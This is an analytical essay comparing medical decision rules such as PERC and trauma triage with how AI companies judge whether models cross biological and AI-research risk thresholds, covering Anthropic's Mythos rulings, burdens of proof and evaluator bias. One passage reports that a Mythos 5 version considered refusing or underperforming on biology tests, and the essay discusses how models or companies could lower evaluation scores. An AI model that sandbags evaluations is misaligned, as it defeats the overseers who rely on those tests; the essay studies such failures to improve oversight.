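The PERC rule (pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria) helps doctors decide whether to test for a blood clot in the lungs. The emergency physician Jeffrey Kline and his colleagues published it in 2004. A patient passes by meeting all eight criteria:

- younger than 50
- pulse below 100
- blood oxygen of at least 95%
- no coughing up of blood
- no use of oestrogen
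- no recent surgery or serious injury
- no earlier clot
- no swelling in one leg

Doctors may use the rule only if they already think the risk of a clot is below 15%. Kline's team wanted the risk among patients who pass to be under 1.8%, because they had calculated with Pauker and Kassirer's method that below this level further testing does more harm than good.

The PROPER trial, published in 2018, tested the PERC rule in 14 French emergency departments with 1,916 patients whom doctors considered low-risk. Each department spent six months using PERC and six months testing as usual, in random order. Over the next three months, one patient in the PERC group (0.1%) had a clot that doctors had missed, compared with none in the other group. The plausible difference was at most 0.8 percentage points, within the 1.5 points the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. PERC also reduced the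 share of patients who had a CT scan from 23% to 13%.

PROPER is good evidence for the rule as French doctors used it. But in the group with usual testing, doctors found clots in only 2.7% of patients, so the typical risk was far below the 15% limit. The trial could not show what happens when doctors call high-risk patients low-risk.

We can estimate this from other studies, which suggest that passing PERC multiplies the odds of a clot by about 0.17. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10% and the patient then passes.

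| The doctor's odds | True risk when she says 10% | True risk after the patient passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three times too high | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Correct | 10% | 1.9% |
| Three times too low | 25% | 5.4% |

A doctor who overestimates risk, as the practitioners in the survey did, will use PERC safely but less often than she could. If she underestimates risk, the criteria still remove most of the danger, but patients go home with three times the risk that Kline's team was willing to accept. Something similar happened in a 2011 European study, where 21% of all patients had a clot, compared with 5.4% of those who met all eight criteria.

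An AI rule would have the same weakness if it applied its criteria only to models that evaluators already considered unlikely to be dangerous. Evaluators who tend to underestimate danger would let through models they should stop, and safety would then depend on how good the criteria are.

### Formulas and experts

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which both a clinician and a formula had predicted something, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest.

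Most of these formulas came from data on past cases, which AI companies lack. But in 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas that give every factor the same weight can also beat experts, and that they often do nearly as well as formulas with carefully fitted weights. Whoever writes such a formula mainly has to know which factors matter and in which direction. A company could therefore write useful criteria without data on past catastrophes, provided its specialists are right about what holds attackers back.

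Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose it correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on 90% of Tuesdays. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, because a broken leg is decisive but too rare for the formula to include. However, experts too often think they have found such an exception.

Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's forecast. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because people made them when they knew something important, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, which tended to reflect optimism. An AI company would risk a similar error if it overrode a criterion because it hoped to release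 a model.

### How the Mythos models fell short of CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 it treated its strongest models as having crossed CB-1 but repeatedly concluded that a Mythos model had not crossed CB-2, most recently in June, September and November.

The June ruling was the closest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the safety documentation published with the model, the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that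 the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5.

This suggests that the model made up for the lack of a specialist, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But six teams are too few to confirm this, because if all the teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

Anthropic had set numerical benchmarks for its automated tests. In one test, models had to predict and design the behaviour of genetic sequences, and the lower benchmark was to beat three quarters of 57 skilled human participants. Mythos 5 met this benchmark, but that did not trigger the threshold because Anthropic considers such tests "necessary but insufficient" as signs of the relevant ability.

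Anthropic placed the model "near the border" but judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Reviewers had seen few new ideas from it, and it often continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. The company also discounted the impressive results because models tend to do worse in real work than in tests and getting the most out of them takes expertise. Both are sensible reasons to discount a score, but Anthropic didn't say by how much.

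Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the exercise was less favourable to non-specialists in September. Specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Experts also rated the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook) to 4 (like a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

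A written scale makes such judgments easier to compare, but a company also needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. If two chemists give a 3 and one gives a 0, the median is 3, the average is 2 and the lowest score is 0. Unless the company chooses one of these in advance, it can pick whichever supports the decision it prefers.

The November ruling concerned Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from new planning exercises. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He complains that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and calls its risk assessments ultimately a "function of vibes".

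Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 and thinks the process usually leads to good decisions. But he worries that models will keep improving gradually until one overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and that the current method might not catch this in advance. A numerical threshold would help with part of that problem. If a company states it before testing, outsiders can tell whether a later "not crossed" finding reflects the model's ability or a change in the company's standard.

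### Why "not crossed" is easier to defend

CB-2 describes an end state, in which a team with the model can do everything from designing a weapon to using it. Evaluators need evidence about the whole process to show that a model has crossed this threshold, but they can argue that it hasn't by pointing to one step that looks weak or uncertain. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so there will always be an uncertain step. Evaluators will therefore tend to conclude that thresholds of this kind haven't been crossed, even when everyone involved is honest.

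When a threshold requires evaluators to confirm that a model can help enough with every stage of a project, they can often miss a model that meets it. Suppose a project has six stages, a model can help enough with all of them, and evaluators have an independent 80% chance of recognising this at each stage. They will confirm all six only 26% of the time.

Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs from Mythos 5 would work, and it listed this as a limitation that compounds the model's weaknesses. But an untested design may still work, so the lack of a test is not evidence that the model is safe. Weaknesses can also change from one model to the next. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 invented citations. By September, it found that a newer model almost never did so but sometimes misdescribed the findings of real papers, which Anthropic counted as a disqualifying weakness.

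A weak step can be a real barrier because an attacker who fails at one stage fails altogether. In the laboratory trial with novices, hardly anyone finished all three core tasks. The reviewers' complaints about Mythos 5.1 are direct evidence that it can't replace a top specialist. "Not crossed" may well have been correct every time, but a rule biased toward that verdict would often produce it even for a model that had crossed the threshold.

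Anthropic took precautions without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. It released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology, and gave only vetted users the unfiltered version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November models. These precautions reduce the harm if a crossing goes undetected, but no stated result required them, so Anthropic could have chosen differently. It also kept its existing security for Mythos 5, although it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unfiltered biological abilities.

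### Warning levels between the thresholds

A company could keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would cover one step that now stops most attackers and would trigger specific safeguards if the model made that step much easier. The company would judge this by results it can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. It would publish the levels before testing and set separate ones for knowledge and hands-on work, because a model may help far more with one than with the other.

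The company would then act on partial evidence. In the six-stage example, suppose it steps up its safeguards once evaluators confirm any four stages. A model that can help with all six would trigger the safeguards 90% of the time, compared with 26% when evaluators must confirm all six. False alarms would also be more common. If a model can help with only three stages, and evaluators wrongly credit it with each of the others 10% of the time, it would trigger the safeguards 15% of the time, compared with almost never under the stricter rule. A false alarm is less disruptive at a warning level if the safeguards are lighter than those for CB-2.

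Suppose a company had promised to act when a model saved a team 30 working days. In the 2026 results, Mythos 5 would have met that threshold in June, with savings of about 70 days, but the newer Mythos 5.2 would have missed it in November, with about 13. These figures aren't comparable because the exercises were different. A company that sets such a threshold needs to keep at least one task the same from model to model, with the same time limit and the same kind of participants.

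The time savings were also graders' estimates. Programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI had saved them even on their own work, so graders may misjudge how long someone else's work would have taken without it. Most participants in the September and November exercises said they could not have finished without the model, but that is also an opinion. Having a control group do the same task without AI would replace these estimates and opinions with a measurement. It would also make the exercise slower and more expensive, and the control group might need months to finish.

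Setting warning levels still requires judgment, because somebody has to decide which bottlenecks matter and how much easier a model can make them to overcome before it is too much. Specialists who underestimate danger may set the levels too high. But they make that decision once, in public and before they know how a particular model will score, so others can challenge it in time.

### How criteria fail

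AI models change every few months, so a criterion that separates dangerous models from harmless ones in one generation may not do so in the next. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a set of virology questions where experts average 22%. A criterion that every new model meets can keep the CB-1 safeguards in place, but it can't help detect when a model reaches CB-2. In AI research, Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

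Companies therefore have to keep writing new criteria, which gives them chances to relax the old ones. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. In June, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, a model had to meet all the grading criteria for all ten pathogens, with every method. Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached even "low concern". But if such levels triggered safeguards, a company should not be able to redefine them between models without outside review.

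Anthropic plans to drop this test because its automatic grader can reject designs that might work and pass designs that wouldn't, so a high score may be weak evidence of real danger. Most biology criteria are also imperfect proxies for danger. Earlier models scored well on written tests but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A company should be free to retire a bad proxy, but it should have a replacement ready first. Otherwise, it could avoid a trigger by finding fault with the test.

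A model's score can also fall even though its ability hasn't. On one long virology task, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82, but Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. It didn't think the model was less capable. A rule that cleared every model scoring below 0.80 would have cleared Mythos 5 because of its writing style.

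Once a score has consequences, people also have a reason to change it. A company could remove only the material a particular test covers from the training data, and the model might then fail the test while still helping with closely related work. The model could also lower the score itself. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the biology tasks, though Anthropic didn't think this changed the results much. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to score higher or lower, but it doesn't stop the model from deliberately underperforming.

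Criteria built around known bottlenecks may miss new routes to harm, and this is the hardest failure to fix. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's revised definition of CB-2 covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might make novel weapons possible. Warning levels could have the same gap, because if a model finds a method that avoids a difficult stage, its score on that stage won't change. Anthropic gave a similar reason for moving away from predefined tests in 2024. Human evaluators are still the best protection against dangers that nobody has written a test for.

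### Criteria that can trigger safeguards but not clear a model

A company can use both criteria and judgment and let either one trigger the safeguards. Under PERC, a doctor skips further tests only if she thinks the risk is below 15% and the patient passes all eight criteria. For an AI model, meeting any criterion would trigger safeguards whatever the evaluators thought, and a model that met none would still need the evaluators to judge it safe.

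In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators biased towards "safe" miss 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. The observable criteria miss 30% and wrongly flag 15%. The evaluators' errors are independent of the criteria's, and missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

| Rule for adding safeguards | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost (one false alarm = 1) |
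|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators decide | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| Criteria decide | 6 | 12 | 66 |
| Either is enough | 2.4 | 15.4 | 37 |
| Both must agree | 11.6 | 0.6 | 105 |

The last row describes a company that adds safeguards only when a model meets a criterion and the evaluators also find it dangerous. This is worse than using either alone, because a biased evaluator can dismiss a correct test result, and a bad test can prevent safeguards from being added even when evaluators are worried. Anthropic's CB-2 rulings were partly like this, since Mythos 5 passed named benchmarks but the company then judged overall that it had not crossed the threshold.

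Doctors can use the Ottawa rules to rule out a fracture, but only because researchers tested the rules on many fractures and found that they missed few. No criterion for biological weapons risk has been tested that way. Until one has, a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model could score higher with better tools.

Letting either the evaluators or the criteria trigger the safeguards works well only if the evaluators catch dangers that the criteria miss. Suppose both rely on the same weak elicitation, so that the evaluators miss every dangerous model that the criteria miss. The combined rule then misses 6 dangerous models instead of 2.4. If the false alarms stay at 15.4, the total loss is 69, slightly worse than using the criteria alone. The evaluators should therefore spend less time reinterpreting the test scores and more time looking for what the tests leave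 out, such as a route to harm that avoids the known bottlenecks.

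## Who must prove what, and who can trigger safeguards

An AI company that doesn't know how far its evaluators underestimate danger can decide in advance that doubt counts against release. A drug regulator does this by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so it refuses to approve a drug when the evidence is unclear, whereas a criminal court puts the burden on the prosecutor and acquits. The AI company can also let more people trigger safeguards.

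### The same 5% under two rules

The evaluator from the earlier examples, whose odds are three times too low, reports a 5% chance that a model is over the threshold, when the true figure is 13.6%. The company wants to apply safeguards to any model for which this chance is above 10%, and it doesn't know about her bias.

If the rule is "act if shown dangerous", the company might add safeguards only when evaluators think a crossing is more likely than not. Her estimate of 5% is far below 50%, so the company releases the model without safeguards. If the rule is "act unless shown safe", the company might add safeguards unless evaluators can put the chance below 1%. Her estimate is above 1%, so the company adds them, which is the right decision even though her estimate is still wrong.

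A burden of proof therefore works much like a safety margin. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and the 10% level of concern means odds of 1 to 9, so the "unless shown safe" rule still works if her odds are up to 11 times too low. The "if shown dangerous" rule would fail even with a perfect evaluator, because it allows models with a 10% to 50% chance of being dangerous to go without safeguards. Her bias raises the top of that range to 75%.

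The two rules also give companies different incentives for testing. A company that runs a few weak tests will rarely find proof of danger, so poor testing speeds up a release under "if shown dangerous" and should delay it under "unless shown safe". That delay depends on evaluators noticing that the tests were weak. If they mistake a low score for proof of safety and report 0.5%, the model is released without safeguards under either rule.

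A company also has to state how strong the proof must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI commits itself to little because it sets no level of assurance. One committee could apply the same wording with a cutoff of 1% and another with a cutoff of 40%.

Anthropic has used both rules. In 2025, it had to apply stronger safeguards to any model that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. The conditions leave some room for doubt, but somebody still has to find that they are met, so a model that evaluators are unsure about doesn't trigger safeguards. If the 2025 rule had applied in August 2026, Anthropic would have needed to show that its models were well short of doubling the pace of progress, when its own central estimate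 was a speedup of just below 2x.

### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls ASL-3, which included filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, as well as more than 100 security controls. The company had not found that the model needed these protections, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them. Acting early also gave staff time to improve the safeguards before they were essential. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was under the threshold.

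Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI then treated GPT-5 the same way and explained the decision in almost identical words.

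These decisions may have been false alarms. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no measurable help for novices, but it was too small to rule out a useful amount. By November 2026, OpenAI had "determined" that its GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold in biology (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That doesn't establish whether ChatGPT agent, a much weaker system, met it too. But if OpenAI's models crossed the threshold at some point between ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2, the safeguards were at most 16 months early.

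In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but it still published the sabotage risk report that a crossing would have required. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Evaluators found it very hard to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. The promise made the report depend instead on whether the model was clearly better than the last one, an easier question that an evaluator who underestimates danger can still answer correctly.

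OpenAI's precautions for Astra were clearly justified, and they were the quickest to be confirmed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced them after a few days of tests, and within a month the company confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. It released the model with stronger safeguards on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

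In the latest and broader example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

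A company can activate safeguards early and still do less than it seems to. Eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal the model. Anthropic argued that a biological attacker was more likely to get past the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could manage a theft. In March it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of backing away from its commitments. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's July decision, points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim. Outsiders learn little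 from an announcement that a company is treating a model as High unless it lists which safeguards are running.

### Letting one worried evaluator escalate

A company can also offset a bias by changing how it combines evaluators' opinions. Suppose five evaluators judge each model. Each one independently spots a crossing half the time and raises a false alarm about 10% of harmless models. If any one of them can trigger the safeguards, the group misses a dangerous model only when all five miss it, so it catches

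1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 97%.

It leaves a harmless model alone only when all five do, so its false alarm rate is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%.

A majority vote still catches only 50% of dangerous models, but false alarms fall below 1%. Acting on the median of the five estimates gives the same decisions as a majority vote, because the median is above the cutoff exactly when at least three estimates are. Similarly, acting on the most worried member's estimate gives the same decisions as letting any one person escalate.

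The 97% holds only if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Suppose they all rely on the same tests, and these tests show nothing wrong with 40% of dangerous models. Each evaluator catches five in six of the rest, and so still catches 50% of all dangerous models. The table compares the two cases for 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, counting a missed crossing as nine times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms are independent in both cases.

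| Who can trigger safeguards | Caught, independent errors | Caught, shared blind spot | False alarm rate | Total cost, independent | Total cost, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, working alone | 50% | 50% | 10% | 98 | 98 |
| Any one of five | 97% | 60% | 41% | 38 | 105 |
| Any two of five | 81% | 60% | 8% | 40 | 79 |
| Majority or median of five | 50% | 58% | 0.9% | 91 | 77 |

When evaluators share a blind spot, letting any one of them escalate is worse than relying on a single evaluator, because the company gets all the extra false alarms but catches few extra problems. Requiring two evaluators to escalate is almost as good as requiring one when their errors are independent and much better when they aren't, so it is a sensible default for a company that doesn't know how correlated its evaluators' errors are.

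Evaluators who share a bias can still make different errors. If five evaluators all underestimate the odds of harm threefold, but also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the highest of their estimates will typically be about 3.2 times their average. Using the highest estimate therefore roughly cancels the bias, while using the median leaves it in place.

Here the selection effect described earlier helps the company, but the size of the correction depends on how much evaluators disagree, not on how biased they are. If they train together and discuss every result, the standard deviation might fall to 0.3. The highest estimate would then be only 1.4 times the average, and most of the threefold bias would remain. A company that uses the most worried member's estimate should therefore collect estimates before the evaluators talk to one another. It should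 also give them different evidence, for example by having one test the model with outside tools.

One person's alarm could also trigger something milder than full safeguards, such as the extra study from an earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If errors are independent, the company would end up applying safeguards to 78% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones. The alarm helps only if the release waits until the study is finished.

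### Who decides now

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

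At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report policy breaches anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can also object, but their objections don't trigger safeguards, however many there are.

Once a model has crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic must get outside review if the risk report has important redactions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that the redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. But the company itself has to conclude that the model crossed the threshold, so evaluators who underestimate the model can prevent the review that might have exposed their error. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request a review regardless of the company's conclusion.

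Anthropic requires its reviewers to meet three tests:

- They must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead.
- They must have reasons to be candid, so their income and reputation can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors can't have one either, or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

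Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment and payment from a central fund would better protect their independence. The timing is also a weakness, because the chief executive has already decided by the time the reviewers comment. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

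METR agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review METR published in November. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, to check safety practices and report incidents. This could reveal a shared blind spot sooner, but the evaluators' listed tasks do not include triggering safeguards.

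At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. The group can ask for more tests or stronger protection but can't impose either. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. Under its 2025 framework, if a model had reached a critical level, one of these bodies had to accept the argument for its safety before the company could generally release it. That put the burden of proof on the team that wanted to release the model, but only after someone had found that it had reached the level.

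Company frameworks have shaped the law in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law specifies how probable a danger must be before a company has to act.

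The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to "act unless shown safe". Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, and normally to have independent outsiders test it. The company still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but European regulators can demand its evidence and have a model restricted or withdrawn.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for stronger legal duties in the United States, through a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the speed of AI development. Such a law could take the choice of reviewer and the final decision away from the company, but only if Congress wrote it that way.

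### Clearances that expire

A finding that a model is below the threshold becomes less reliable over time, because users find better ways to draw out its abilities. A company can account for this by giving each clearance an expiration date, after which it treats the model as over the threshold unless evaluators clear it again.

How long a clearance should last depends on how biased the evaluators are. Suppose they clear a model at a 4% chance of danger, the level of concern is 10%, and new tools raise the odds of danger by 20% a month. If the 4% was correct, the model reaches 10% after 5.4 months. If the evaluators' odds were half the true odds, the model started at 7.7% and reaches 10% after 1.6 months. A six-month clearance would be too long even if the 4% was correct.

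Anthropic's experience shows why companies don't test constantly. In 2024 it finished one of its quarterly rounds of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It doubled the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is worthwhile if it improves the tests enough to outweigh the error added by three more months of new tools, which in the example is a factor of 1.7 in the odds.

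Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that an internal model is much riskier, it analyses that model within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU code usually have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company that misses one of these deadlines has broken a promise, but the model keeps its old clearance. If clearances expired, a delay would trigger the safeguards, so the team that wants to keep offering the model would have a reason to finish the tests on time.

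### Moving the threshold as a model approaches it

A company can escape any burden of proof by changing what it has to prove. OpenAI once promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but dropped that rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Experts disagreed about the rewrite, which also defined risks more clearly. OpenAI also gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). One condition, according to AiNews, is that OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the industry norm, but that is weak protection if the norm is falling.

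A reasonable revision can look suspicious because of its timing. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, the same month Astra came under suspicion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic revised its AI research threshold twice in the months before its models came close to reaching it. Companies often discover that their wording is unclear only when they apply it to a real model, so a ban on all changes would prevent them from correcting mistakes.

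Anthropic has a partial rule of this kind. It publishes a list of safety goals and tries not to weaken them just because it can't reach them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or changed, so readers can compare. One goal, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, almost three months early, was to build an internal system as good at finding ways past its filters as all the participants in its public bounty programme. The rule covers safety projects but not capability thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to those thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

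A stronger rule would let a company tighten a threshold at any time but apply a looser one only to models whose training starts after the change. Models already in training or testing would have to satisfy both versions. The company could then fix unclear wording without clearing the model that had exposed the problem. California already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework, which helps outsiders notice a looser threshold but doesn't delay the change.

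### The case against precaution

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, "act unless shown safe" means acting every time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities, so evaluators who take this argument seriously might never clear a capable model. Precautions would then be permanent, and the company could save the money it spends on evaluations. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards have become permanent, since the company now promises to maintain or improve them, but by 2026 it was treating its strongest models as having crossed the threshold. Permanent filters are tolerable if their drawbacks are small. A permanent halt to development would be much harder to justify by doubt alone, so a company should demand more evidence before halting development than before adding filters.

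False alarms also harm users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Restricting access can also make the world less safe, because defenders who can't use the model will find fewer flaws before attackers do. Counting these losses as part of the harm from a false alarm raises how probable danger must be to justify safeguards.

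Frequent alarms can also make people less likely to act on them. Hospital staff who hear false alarms all day become slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose only 5 of 100 models are over the threshold and any one of five evaluators can escalate. If their errors are independent, they will raise about 44 alarms, of which 5 are real. If managers get used to the alarms and ignore half of them, the company catches 48% of the dangerous models, slightly fewer than a single evaluator would catch if managers acted on all her alarms. Requiring two evaluators to agree cuts the number of alarms to about 12, of which 4 are real.

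Anthropic's objection, mentioned earlier, is that a pause by one careful company may leave the field to developers with weaker protections. Whether that raises the overall risk depends on how much more useful a rival's model is to attackers and what share of them would switch to it. Nobody has measured that share. Suppose the rival's model is three times as useful to an attacker because its filters are worse. If the careful company withdraws its model, total risk rises if more than a third of the attackers who would have used it switch to the rival, and falls if fewer do.

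The objection is much weaker against filters than against a pause. A company that adds filters keeps most of its customers, and an attacker who can't get past them can at worst go to a rival's model that would have helped him anyway. Every developer can also use the objection, including the least careful one. Amodei thinks good practice can spread instead, because companies compete for staff who care about safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the employers they turned down. OpenAI's precaution for ChatGPT agent came two months after Anthropic's for Opus 4, which is weak evidence of imitation because both companies had been preparing for such models. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

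Even if Anthropic is right about pauses, its argument concerns what a company should do after a model crosses a threshold, not whether the model has crossed it. An evaluator who lowers her estimate because rivals are careless confuses the two questions. Anthropic's policy separates them by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

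## Setting tolerated error rates and checking them

A company can lower its cutoff or require proof that a model is safe before releasing it, and still not know how many dangerous models it misses. Trauma surgeons and breast-screening programmes face a similar problem, so they set limits on each kind of error in advance and then count the errors. This is much easier for them than for AI companies because they see thousands of cases a year and often find out later what was wrong with the patient.

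### Limits for ambulance crews

Ambulance crews have a few minutes to decide whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, a hospital that keeps surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. Under-triage means taking a severely injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage means taking someone with minor injuries to a trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of less than 5% under-triage but accepts 25% to 35% over-triage.

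The College allows more over-triage than under-triage because over-triage mostly wastes money and staff time, while under-triage can kill patients. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study of patients who needed a full trauma team. Of those who didn't get one, 30% died, compared with 21% of those who did. The College makes an exception for disasters, when a rush of patients with minor injuries can delay care for the severely injured.

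Suppose a region has 100 severely injured patients, and its crews miss five and take the other 95 to trauma centres. If 35% of all the people they take there have only minor injuries, that is about 51 people. The College's limits therefore allow about ten unnecessary trips for every missed patient.

Hospitals have to agree on who was severely injured before they can count misses. Many use the Injury Severity Score and count anyone with 16 points or more. If they count only preventable deaths, the College's goal drops to 1% or less. Schellenberg's *Trauma Team Activation* describes a hospital with 16% under-triage by the score, where only 14% of the missed patients had died or needed an emergency operation or procedure. The score can also understate the severity of a stab wound that damages a single artery. Any audit of AI evaluators would have the same difficulty, since it needs a reliable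 way to tell which models were dangerous.

The error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (2026). Their figures give two very different rates for each kind of error.

| Error | As a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patient at an ordinary hospital | all severely injured patients | 63.5% |
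| Severely injured patient at an ordinary hospital | all patients at ordinary hospitals | 10.4% |
| Patient with minor injuries at a trauma centre | all patients with minor injuries | 12.3% |
| Patient with minor injuries at a trauma centre | all patients at trauma centres | 52.9% |

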